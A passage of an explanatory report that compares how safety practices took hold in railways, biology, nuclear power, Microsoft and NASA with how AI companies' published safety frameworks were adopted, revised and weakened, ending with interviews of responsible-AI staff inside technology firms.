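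*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) explains how Microsoft turned a month of emergency security work into a routine. Under the Security Development Lifecycle, or SDL, a product team gets a security adviser at the planning stage, works out how attackers might misuse the design, and checks its code with automated tools and human reviewers. Two to six months before the software is finished, the central security team carries out a Final Security Review. The product team answers a questionnaire, and for a major release specialists try to break into the software. If the review finds many faults, the proper response is to go back and correct the earlier stage that failed to catch them.

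The review resembles an evaluation gate, though Lipner and Howard say it is not simply pass or fail. It gives senior managers a picture of the product's security, and they still have to decide what to do about it. The central team had existed for two years before the memo, and it gained authority and a fixed place in the schedule afterwards.

In Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, Lipner dates the SDL's launch to July 2004. The following March, he and Howard wrote that the process was still "becoming mandatory" for software that handled personal data, connected to a network or served organisations. Some teams outside the Windows division complained that it suited only Windows, and the security staff had to adapt it. Lipner also cites tests by an outside researcher, Dan Kaminsky, who found 126 exploitable faults in the 2003 version of Microsoft Office and seven potential ones in the 2010 version,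 a 94 per cent reduction. Better programming tools probably contributed to the fall, and this account draws only on Microsoft's side.

### How long each change took

The table shows separately how long organisations could have acted voluntarily and how long they took after a law, a letter, an accident or a memo changed the situation. The railway and nuclear cases have two rows each because how long adoption took depends on what counts as finished.

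| Case | Voluntary period | Time from the turning point |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic couplers | Patent in 1873 to act in 1893: 1893 − 1873 = 20 years | Act in March 1893 to final deadline in August 1900: 7 years 5 months |
| Air brakes | Patent in 1869 to act in 1893: 1893 − 1869 = 24 years | Act in March 1893 to 85 per cent minimum in June 1910: 17 years 3 months |
| Recombinant DNA | First joined DNA in 1972 to letter in 1974: 1974 − 1972 = about 2 years | Letter in July 1974 to guidelines in June 1976: 1 year 11 months |
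| INPO, founding | First commercial plant in December 1957 to accident in March 1979: 21 years 3 months | Accident in March 1979 to founding in December 1979: 9 months |
| INPO, letter to Peach Bottom's owner | As above | Accident in March 1979 to letter in January 1988: 8 years 10 months |
| Microsoft | Advisory team in January 2000 to memo in January 2002: 2 years | Memo in January 2002 to SDL launch in July 2004: 2 years 6 months |

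Most entries in the last column measure adoption or a legal deadline, and only the Peach Bottom letter shows a practice under serious pressure. INPO's two rows are about eight years apart. If Microsoft's programme had a similar test, such as senior managers delaying a major product because it failed the Final Security Review, the time to that test would measure embedding better than the 30 months to launch.

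For the railways, most of the delay came before the law. If Congress had passed the same act in 1883 and companies had taken the same time to comply, the final coupler deadline would have fallen in 1890. A campaign can considerably shorten the wait for a rule, but it has less effect on the time needed to comply, which depends on what has to change. The railways had to re-equip an enormous fleet during a depression, while laboratories had to alter procedures and sometimes rooms. An AI company setting up an evaluation gate has no fleet to refit, so Microsoft's two and a half years seem a better guide than the railways' seven. Even to move at that speed, Microsoft needed an order from the head of the company and a halt to work on a major product.

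In all four histories, organisations copied a practice, usually after another group had chosen or tried it. Railways copied a coupler that an engineers' association had chosen, and Microsoft's other divisions copied a pause in development that the .NET group had tried. Copying was least effective for freight couplers, where a railway gained little from adopting before its neighbours did.

### When the routine survives and the standard slips

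Microsoft's later history shows how hard it is to tell whether a practice has lasted. In May and June 2023 a hacking group that investigators linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 MEO Intrusion* (2024), an official US investigation, called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and concluded that the company had "drifted away" from the priorities in Gates's memo.

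The hackers forged logins with a digital signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and planned to retire in March 2021. Microsoft used to replace such keys by hand, but it stopped after a replacement contributed to a large outage in 2021, although it had not finished building an automatic replacement system. The safety practice lapsed because it interfered with keeping the service running, some 19 years after Gates told employees how to handle such conflicts.

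None of this proves that the SDL had lapsed. Microsoft designed it for writing software that customers would install themselves, while the failure was in running an online service. Product teams may have completed every review without covering the newer risk. When new staff take a practice for granted, as Tolbert and Zucker describe, they may not ask whether it still covers the company's main dangers.

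Microsoft started another programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that more than 99 per cent of full-time employees have completed mandatory security training, and that a stronger form of login protects 99.97 per cent of the company's user-device pairs. These self-reported figures measure penetration, which a determined management can raise within two or three years. The lapse of 2021 was a failure of persistence, and it will take much longer to know whether the new programme does better.

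### Challenger and Columbia

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation of how safety standards slip inside an organisation. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she studied why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. A booster rocket leaked burning gas, and all seven people aboard died. Rubber rings sealed the joints between the booster's sections, and under the original design hot gas should never have touched them.

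After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of the rings. They investigated, calculated that a ring could lose much more material and still seal, and recommended flying again. NASA's reviewers accepted their reasoning. Later flights came back with damage, some of it worse, and each time engineers and managers went through much the same steps, recognising a danger, analysing it, declaring the risk acceptable and launching. Each safe return made the next piece of damage look less alarming, because they compared it with earlier damage instead of the original design. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance.

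In 1985 managers imposed a formal constraint that prohibited launches until they had dealt with the seals, but waived it before every later flight. On the evening before the accident, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching in unusually cold weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, which was incomplete, in effect asking them to prove that the launch was unsafe, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice.

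Vaughan argues that NASA's managers mostly followed the rules. They held the reviews, filled in the forms and recorded the waivers. A researcher who measured embedding by whether the reviews took place would have rated the agency highly. The equivalent for an evaluation gate would be a company that runs every test before every release but accepts a slightly worse result after each uneventful launch.

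Some people did not find the damage normal, which is a difficulty for Vaughan's account. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his managers in writing in July 1985 that a seal failure could kill people. Vaughan replies that the engineers still supported launches in the formal reviews until the evening before the accident. This suggests that normalisation happened in the official record of acceptable risk more than in everyone's private opinion. It also makes pressure to keep to the launch schedule hard to distinguish from honest misjudgement, because people would have signed the same forms in either case.

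After the accident NASA redesigned the joint, stopped shuttle flights for 32 months and created a new headquarters office for safety. On 1 February 2003, 17 years after Challenger, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing another seven people. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch and made a hole that let in hot gas.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that August and found a history much like that of the seals. The design rules did not allow foam to hit the shuttle. Yet cameras had recorded foam coming off on more than 80 per cent of the flights with usable pictures, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for photographs of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests. Engineers again had to show that something was wrong before they could get the means to check.

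The board also found that NASA's safety staff got their money and authority from the shuttle programme they were supposed to check. The programme had lost about 40 per cent of its purchasing power over the previous decade, and managers were working towards a set deadline for completing part of the International Space Station. NASA had permanently fixed the seals, but its wider reforms had not given anyone outside the programme enough independent power to stop a flight.

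The two investigations are not fully independent evidence for the same theory, because Vaughan advised the Columbia board and helped write its comparison with Challenger. However, the foam strikes, the refused requests for photographs and the budget cuts are documented and do not depend on the theory.

### Drug makers after serious errors

In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) used NASA's two shuttle accidents to develop a theory, then tested it on every company that introduced an approved drug in the United States between 1997 and 2004. They proposed that a serious error pushes a company towards safety and away from other aims, such as innovation. Over time the effect weakens, other aims regain attention, and the company becomes more likely to make another error.

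Polidoro explains in Avnet's *Never Again…* that 33 per cent of the 146 companies in the study, or about 48, had a serious drug error in the period. Afterwards these companies applied for significantly fewer patents and did more drug testing, but later the pattern reversed. Polidoro's reasons, as summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?*, are that the press and public lose interest, the absence of new errors makes people feel safe, and launching products or cutting costs comes to seem more urgent.

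This sample is better evidence than a pair of famous accidents because it also includes companies without a serious error, but the measures are indirect. A company may apply for fewer patents after an error because it is short of money or busy with lawsuits, and it may run more trials because a regulator demands them. Patent and trial counts also reflect where a company put its effort, and are weak evidence of whether its next drug was safer.

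If the theory is right, reforms that push all other work aside may be among the least durable, because the rest of the company then has to catch up on delayed work. Microsoft could not suspend development indefinitely, but after its month-long pause it kept a review that fitted into the ordinary schedule. The same reasoning favours building days for testing into every release plan over halting releases after each scare.

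### Whether disasters produce fast change

Of the four histories, only Three Mile Island shows an industry changing quickly after a disaster, though people often generalise from it. The biologists acted before any accident, and Microsoft responded to computer worms that cost customers money. The railways continued to have thousands of deaths and injuries every year, mostly one at a time, for two decades after a remedy was available.

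Historians and safety experts prefer to write about accidents that changed something, so their accounts make disasters look more likely to lead to quick reform than they are. Suppose 20 industries each have a disaster and five of them reform quickly. If people write books about those five and one of the other 15, a reader will find that five out of six disasters led to quick reform, when the true proportion is one in four.

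The nuclear industry had warnings before Three Mile Island. A reactor near Detroit partly melted in 1966, and in 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled much of its emergency cooling equipment. The government eventually tightened its fire rules after Browns Ferry, but the utilities created nothing like INPO after either event. Bhopal was far deadlier than Three Mile Island, yet members of Responsible Care improved no faster than other chemical firms.

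Nuclear utilities in 1979 were unusual in how much each stood to lose from an accident at another company's plant. The title of Rees's book, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this. The public and the government were unlikely to distinguish carefully between one company's reactors and another's, so a second meltdown anywhere could have closed them all. The utilities also insured one another against some of the costs of an accident. Most had a regional monopoly, so a company could tell other utilities about its mistakes, or lend its best engineers to inspect their plants, without helping a competitor.

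AI companies partly meet the first of these conditions, because a catastrophe involving one company's model could bring restrictions on all of them. But they compete for the same customers and staff, and a less serious accident might just send a company's customers to its rivals, who would then have little reason to help it avoid another.

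## What AI companies' published safety frameworks show

AI companies put dates on their safety frameworks, and outsiders have archived nearly every version, so adoption is easier to time in this industry than in most. Comparing successive versions also shows which promises lasted.

### Twelve frameworks in seventeen months

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects the public versions of twelve companies' safety frameworks. The table gives the date of each company's first version.

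| Date | Company | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | 1 |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI | 2 |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind | 3 |
| 17 June 2024 | Naver | 4 |
| 2 July 2024 | Magic | 5 |
| 3 February 2025 | Meta | 6 |
| 6 February 2025 | G42 | 7 |
| 8 February 2025 | Microsoft | 8 |
| 9 February 2025 | Amazon | 9 |
| 10 February 2025 | xAI (draft) | 10 |
| 11 February 2025 | Cohere | 11 |
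| 17 February 2025 | Nvidia | 12 |

At the Seoul summit of 21 and 22 May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Four more companies made the same promise later. Seven of the twelve published frameworks came out between 3 and 17 February 2025, compared with five in the previous sixteen months. Nvidia was a few days late, and xAI met the deadline with a draft but didn't publish the final version until August.

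Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) noted in the *International AI Safety Report* that the number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025. According to Zhu's dates, the whole increase came in the first seven weeks of the year. METR still counted twelve companies in December, and Zhu's collection, which runs to July 2026, also covers twelve. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories that have published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM has only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on devices. A deadline without a penalty therefore led seven companies to publish within about a fortnight, but eight of the twenty signatories still lacked the kind of framework they had promised.

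The AI companies published their frameworks in a burst around a deadline, then stopped after just over half had done so. Imitation alone is unlikely to produce this pattern, because in the diffusion model adoption through imitation speeds up only gradually. Companies that made no promise to publish provide a rough comparison. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework, although they could read the same examples as everyone else. But companies that already meant to publish had more reason to sign, so the promise itself may explain only part of the difference.

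Imitation is a more plausible explanation for the first three frameworks than for the later ones. Anthropic published before the Seoul deadline existed, and OpenAI followed within three months. But METR was promoting the idea at the time, so both companies may have been responding to the same campaign. Google DeepMind published four days before the Seoul summit, which suggests that the date mattered to it too. At the summit, governments organised a public promise with a deadline, which was a form of mobilisation but not a mandate.

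Many of the frameworks cover the same topics. Of the twelve that METR compared, eleven cover the protection of model files and nine define thresholds for dangerous abilities. Companies may have copied one another, but signatories of the Seoul commitments had also agreed to include certain content, such as thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, so they would have written similar documents even if they had worked separately.

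The companies' frameworks differ more in their details than in their outlines. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared how three leading companies decide that a model has become too useful for cyberattacks. OpenAI had two thresholds, based on what a model can do. Google DeepMind had one, based on how much harm the model would add. Anthropic had none, because version 3.0 of its policy dropped a category that an earlier version had left undecided. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's "High" level without crossing Google DeepMind's threshold. If these companies were copying one another, after more than two years they had not copied the thresholds that trigger safeguards.

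### What California and the European Union made compulsory

Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The requirement also covers models they use only internally, and each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. Stelling and colleagues caution that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new text with a justification.

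The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and a company can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria and assess it at least once a year. They must send the office any update within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. The Code also sets some of the framework's content. For example, risk levels must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the company's model has reached.

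The California law gives companies more freedom to choose what they promise. Companies can be fined for breaching their own frameworks, so a cautious lawyer might advise them to promise less. It is now safer to publish a framework than not to, but a demanding framework carries more risk than it did before.

The new legal deadline also seems to have prompted companies to publish new frameworks. Anthropic issued a separate Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, and xAI replaced its framework on 30 December, two days before the law took effect. OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. A company with two documents can put its legal duties in one and its broader ambitions in the other, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell which promises it has to keep.

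Six of the twelve companies issued a new version of their main framework between January and July 2026: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. Five others, Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia, have never issued a second numbered or dated version. Their promises have lasted on paper, but a framework may also go unchanged because nobody uses it.

### How much companies copied from one another

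Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas of risk management. Scores on each criterion ranged from zero, if a framework did not mention the subject, to 100 per cent, if it covered the subject fully. Firm promises scored higher than statements about what a company "may" do.

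Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The median was 18 per cent. The two highest scorers are young companies, but so is the lowest.

The researchers then calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best passage on every criterion from any of the twelve frameworks. For example, if one company scored 80 and zero on two criteria and another scored zero and 80, each would average 40, but a company that adopted the better passage on each criterion would score 80. For the real frameworks, this combined score is 54 per cent, three times the median.

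| Area | Median score | Score with every best passage |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides, who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks (security and safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis of risks (thresholds and tolerances) | 17% | 39% |

All this material was public, and borrowing a paragraph takes little effort, so the gap is evidence that companies imitated the idea of having a framework much more than the strongest commitments inside it.

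The gap is widest in governance, where companies could catch up without new science. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50 per cent for explaining how they decide whether a model may proceed. But seven scored zero on internal audit, eight on having an executive risk officer and nine on having a management committee for risk. These arrangements, which banks and nuclear operators have used for decades, give someone other than the people building and selling the product a right to question it. Hannan and Freeman would treat that as a change to the organisation's core. Companies have less worth copying in risk analysis, where even the best passages combined scored only 39 per cent.

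One objection is that the companies had little chance to copy one another's first versions, because seven of them published within about a fortnight. Revisions are a fairer test, and Stelling and colleagues examined one from each of two companies. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to outside testing of its safeguards, but in the August version it said only that it might give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Neither company moved towards its peers' best practice on these points.

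Clauses that let a company relax its safeguards in light of competitors' models became common among the leading companies. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 contained a related exception, and that September Google DeepMind allowed itself to consider how much risk its model added beyond what competitors' models already posed. The companies may have copied this permission from one another, or each may have responded to the same competition.

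The figure of 54 per cent probably overstates what a company could easily achieve. It is based on the highest of twelve scores on each criterion, including any that were too generous. Some of the best passages also come from companies with less capable models, which can promise strict measures they are unlikely to have to use. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of one such company, G42. That framework came third overall and set the top score on several governance criteria. The scores also apply only to the text, so a company with careful staff and a short document would score badly.

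### How the promises changed

Zhu mainly studied what happens to commitments when companies revise their frameworks. Zhu defined a commitment as any statement that binds the company to a practice, from "must" down to "may". Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed each earlier commitment, or moved it to another document. Commitments that appeared only in the later version counted as additions. The comparison produced 710 entries in total.

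A change was material if it altered the scope of a commitment, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was, how much the company would disclose, or the consequences of a test result. Rewording that didn't change a commitment's effect was not counted.

Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 per cent) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. The earlier versions contained 536 commitments, so companies weakened, removed or moved 43 per cent of them at the next revision Zhu examined. The median gap between versions was about eight and a half months. These written commitments changed very quickly by the standards of the industrial histories.

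Zhu also asked whether a reader could learn of each change from the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. Companies published accounts for eight of the twelve pairs, which contained 392 material changes, including additions.

| Treatment in the company's account | Example | Share of the 392 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Meta's changelog records that its response to a "high" risk changed from not releasing a model to releasing it with safeguards | 36% |
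| Partly announced | Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds, but did not mention dropping a doubled rate of AI progress as a benchmark | 34% |
| Silent | OpenAI weakened a promise of access for outside researchers and governments, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentions it | 30% |

Companies failed to identify 64 per cent of material changes under Zhu's strict test, which counts a change as identified only if the company's account gives both the commitment, or a recognisable group of commitments, and the direction of the change. Under the lenient test, which excuses partly announced changes, the figure was 30 per cent.

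The finding that 75 per cent of changes weakened a commitment leaves out the 173 additions. Counting every addition as a strengthening would reduce that share to about 48 per cent. This would be too generous, because a new commitment can be vague and a third of the additions come from Meta's 2026 framework. But the 75 per cent figure on its own may give the impression that frameworks are shrinking, when many have gained new material. Zhu also classed any change that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as a weakening. Excluding these changes reduces the figure from 75 to 70 per cent.

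The 64 per cent figure depends on which revisions are counted and how changes are grouped. Zhu excluded five Anthropic revisions because the company published marked-up copies showing every edit, so nothing in them was hidden. The calculation also excludes xAI's four revisions, because xAI published no account of any of them. Treating xAI's 88 material changes as unannounced would raise the figure to 71 per cent. Grouping changes by section lowers it to 49 per cent, because mentioning one change in a section then counts as announcing every change in that section.

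Another weakness is that Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. A version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, helped with the first pass, Zhu reviewed many of the results, and further runs of Claude models served as checks. The models' coding mostly matched Zhu's on whether a change was material and which way it went, but matched much less closely on whether the company had announced it. On that question, two models that had not taken part in the first pass scored 0.59 and 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even a tentative conclusion.

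Nearly all of these disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced, a distinction on which the strict test depends. The two models' strict rates were only three to six percentage points below Zhu's on the same sample, so the overall figure is more reliable than the agreement scores suggest. Using Claude to judge its maker's policies is another reason for caution, though the results show no obvious bias towards Anthropic. The final coding classed 93 per cent of the traced changes in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy as weakenings, and leaving Anthropic out lowers the overall share from 75 to 67 per cent.

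Under the strict test, companies failed to identify 70 per cent of weakenings and 52 per cent of strengthenings. Zhu interprets this difference as a sign of decoupling, since an organisation concerned with appearances would advertise what it adds and be quieter about what it loosens. But under the lenient test the figures are 33 and 30 per cent, so the difference depends on the same disputed line. The difference also concerns only how companies describe their policies.

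The new California law has had no obvious effect. In revisions before 1 January 2026, 78 per cent of traced changes weakened a commitment, compared with 72 per cent afterwards, so the threat of fines does not seem to have led companies to promise less. Changes also did not become easier to find once companies had to justify them. Companies failed to identify 60 per cent of changes before that date and 67 per cent after it. This second comparison covers only three earlier revisions and five later ones, so it could easily miss a real effect. Zhu proposes that the law require companies to list each changed commitment and say whether it became stronger or weaker, because a company can justify a revision in general terms without revealing what it altered.

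### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's promise to pause is the best-known commitment that later changed. Version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, divided models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own precautions. Anthropic committed to pause training more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever it could build them but could not yet take the precautions for their level.

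Version 2.0 replaced this general promise in October 2024. If a model needed level 3 safeguards that Anthropic could not provide immediately, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Its chief executive and the executive in charge of the policy could approve simpler or faster measures that gave the same assurance. Zhu found no mention of the original pause's removal in the changelog. Version 2.2, from May 2025, kept a narrower commitment to pause training sufficiently capable models until Anthropic had level 3 security in place.

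Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026, made the company's commitment to delay development or release depend on its competitors. Anthropic promised to delay as needed if it had, or would soon have, a highly capable model and there was clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. The promise would lapse if Anthropic no longer believed it had a significant lead.

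Suppose Anthropic has a model that needs stronger safeguards, which will take two more months, and a rival is one month behind. Under version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to wait. Under version 2.2, it could go ahead with interim measures if they gave equal assurance, but it had to pause training of comparable or stronger models if it lacked the required security. The delay clause in version 3.0 does not apply, because Anthropic has no significant lead.

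The general promise lasted 13 months, and the narrower one ended 16 months later. Revisions have since become more frequent. METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.4 as the latest, and Zhu dates it to 8 July 2026, so there have been four more revisions in less than five months.

Anthropic's decision to rewrite its policy suggests that people there expected the text to constrain them. If the policy had been only for display, the company could have kept the impressive wording and ignored it. The rewrite therefore counts against simple decoupling, but it is poor evidence that safety practices last, because the company removed the constraint before having to meet it at the higher safety levels.

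### Revision as learning

Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, argued in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that it is better to publish rough commitments early and improve them with experience than to wait for the science to mature. An if-then commitment has the form "if a model can do this, we will have these safeguards in place, and we will delay if we have to". Karnofsky argued that companies could agree on such conditions without agreeing on how soon the danger would arrive. Voluntary use would show which rules worked and could help prepare for regulation.

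The approach has had some practical results. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all applied stronger safeguards to new models in 2025, because their tests could not rule out that the models might help someone make biological weapons. The companies had planned for roughly this situation before they had such models, which they might not have done if they had waited for a perfect threshold.

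If Karnofsky is right, a company can change a commitment without breaking it. Companies may have promised too much early on because the burdens were still distant, in which case honest corrections would loosen more commitments than they tightened. The 75 per cent figure therefore does not show whether companies were learning from experience or retreating from their commitments. The reasons companies give for particular changes are more informative. The US National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA after experiments had failed to produce the hazards the rules were meant to prevent. An AI company could similarly justify loosening a commitment by showing that one of its tests had repeatedly raised false alarms.

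Anthropic gave a different explanation for dropping the unilateral pause. It wrote that it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments" that were difficult but achievable in the current environment, and that the whole industry needed to address some risks together. Anterola and colleagues quote its description of safety as "a collective action problem", in which the overall risk depends on several developers. This argument is about competitors and does not address whether the models have turned out to be less dangerous than Anthropic feared.

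The argument has some force, because if one careful company stops while less careful ones carry on, the public may be no safer and the careful company loses customers and influence. But a rule that excuses any company without a clear lead works badly when every company follows it. If three companies are within two months of one another, none has to wait, although each might have been willing to if it were well ahead. The commitment is then weakest in a close race, when the pressure to skip precautions is greatest. California's law does not solve this, because each company still writes its own conditions for stopping.

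Anthropic explained the decision publicly and at length, and Stelling and colleagues contrast this with the unexplained changes by xAI and Google DeepMind. But the same revision made 86 material changes, and by Zhu's strict test the announcement did not identify 58 of them. One of the 58 was the removal of a promise to keep a list of other abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

### What companies did after promising

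There is less public evidence about companies' conduct. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI published no model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits, for Grok 4, released in July 2025, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. They add that Grok 4 exceeded the cyber thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and that the final version, published the following month, omitted them. The draft thresholds did not stop the release, though the dates do not establish why xAI removed them.

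The broadest check on AI companies' conduct is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which covers an earlier set of promises. In July 2023 the White House persuaded seven AI companies to accept eight voluntary commitments on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The study divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's publications for evidence that it had met them by the end of 2024.

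The average company met 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple, which had had only a few months to meet them, scored lowest, at 13 per cent. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to market them. The companies did much worse at protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The study gives two averages for this commitment, 17 and 22.9 per cent. The lower one fits its other figures, since eleven companies scored zero, three met two of the three indicators, and none met all three.

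The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the September group averaged 45. Similarly, hospitals that adopted quality management late seem to have gained less from it. But the two groups of signatories were also in different businesses. Some later signatories did not build the most powerful models, so parts of the agreement hardly applied to them. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, signing may have changed little, but the study has no earlier scores to test this.

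The scores also depend on what companies chose to disclose. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private, so a zero does not prove that it did nothing. In other cases the method was generous, giving companies that generated no audio or images credit for labelling such content.

The indicator closest to an evaluation gate was whether a company empowered its trust and safety team, the staff who work to prevent harmful uses of its products. To meet it, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks. Only Google and Inflection did so, by building the team's assessments into launch preparations and authorising the team to block malicious users. The other fourteen companies may have given similar teams as much power without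 saying so publicly.

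## What interviews and surveys inside AI companies show

Published documents reveal little about how much authority safety staff have inside AI companies. Three groups of researchers interviewed people in these jobs between late 2019 and July 2023.

The interviews predate frontier safety frameworks, with the last taking place two months before Anthropic published the first one. Most interviewees worked on AI ethics or "responsible AI", which deals with harms such as a model working worse for some groups of users than for others. None of the studies was designed to examine the teams that now test whether models can help with weapons or cyberattacks. But ethics staff had much the same problem as those testers, because they had to persuade a product team to spend time on checks and sometimes to change or delay a product.

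### Who agreed to talk

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) sorts the practices people described into common, emerging and hoped-for ones. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) examines the obstacles that ethics staff face, and draws partly on about 40 hours of industry talks and webinars. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) asks which practices become standard in a company and whether its products change as a result.

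| Study | Interviews held | People interviewed | Where they worked | Agreed to recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rakova and colleagues | Late 2019 | 26 | 19 organisations, mostly in the United States | 11 |
| Ali and colleagues | Around 2022 | 25 | Technology and consulting firms, universities | 21 |
| Ahlawat and colleagues | February to July 2023 | 26 | 8 technology companies in the United States | 22 |

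Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and fewer than one in six took part. Many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from their company's lawyers. This could bias the results in either direction, because staff with the most to reveal may have been the least free to speak, and people with a grievance may have been the most eager to. All three groups of researchers also asked interviewees to suggest other participants, which tends to bring in people who know and agree with one another.

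Anonymity made people more willing to talk, but it also means no one can compare their accounts with what their companies released. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed an average of more than three people per company, so several people who gave the same answer may have been describing the same team. None of the researchers watched a release decision or recorded when a practice began and when it became routine. The interviews therefore help explain why practices become embedded slowly or quickly, but they don't measure how long it takes.

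### Work that depended on individuals

In late 2019, 14 of the 26 people whom Rakova and colleagues interviewed were doing responsible AI work alone, and 11 were doing it in addition to their official jobs. Only seven of the 26 efforts were less than a year old, so at least seven people were still working alone on efforts that had lasted a year or more.

Most of the organisations acted only after bad publicity or under legal pressure. Some staff got attention by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models due for release. This early work depended on people who could stop at any time. They had trouble getting credit for it in their performance reviews, and some risked their careers.

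By 2023 the work looked more professional, with only five of the 26 people in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues working as contractors or volunteers. However, the researchers found many interviewees by searching LinkedIn for titles such as "responsible AI", which would mostly turn up people with official roles, so the two samples do not establish a trend. Official roles were not secure. One company laid off a senior full-time ethics employee and informally asked a volunteer to continue some of the work.

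When Rakova and colleagues asked people to describe an ideal future, most imagined that companies would require a responsible AI review, in effect an evaluation gate, before releasing a new feature. The researchers also ran a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted employees, internal committees, investors and board members to be able to stop an AI system without being overruled. The participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI and had just heard the researchers' early findings, so their agreement is not surprising. Their wishes indicate what they thought companies lacked in 2019 but don't show what companies did later.

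### Launches, targets and reorganisations

In the study by Ali and colleagues, product teams were mostly friendly to the ethics staff. But senior managers had not given ethics staff enough money or people, or the authority to require changes, and had not made ethics reviews compulsory. The staff therefore had to rely on persuasion. One staff member identified the most influential member of a product team before presenting results. Another avoided the words "ethics" and "fairness" and offered to help the team make a better product. Ali and colleagues call such people ethics entrepreneurs because they try to establish a new practice without the power to order it.

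Product teams often became less friendly towards ethics staff when a launch was near. They tended to consult those staff after training a model, when any serious change would cause a delay. Managers also judged product teams by targets such as revenue or user numbers, and a precaution that might reduce either needed strong evidence in its favour. An intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged was responsible for showing that precautions would save more money than they cost, but he never saw evidence that was concrete enough.

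The same intern had three bosses in three months. Technology companies reorganise their teams often, and each reorganisation could break up the relationships that ethics staff relied on. The surgeons who changed their hospital's working hours met regularly with their allies, which would be difficult if the allies kept changing jobs. Frequent reorganisation is compatible with structural inertia because, in Hannan and Freeman's terms, it changes only the periphery. A company can rearrange its teams every few months and still leave product managers in charge of every release.

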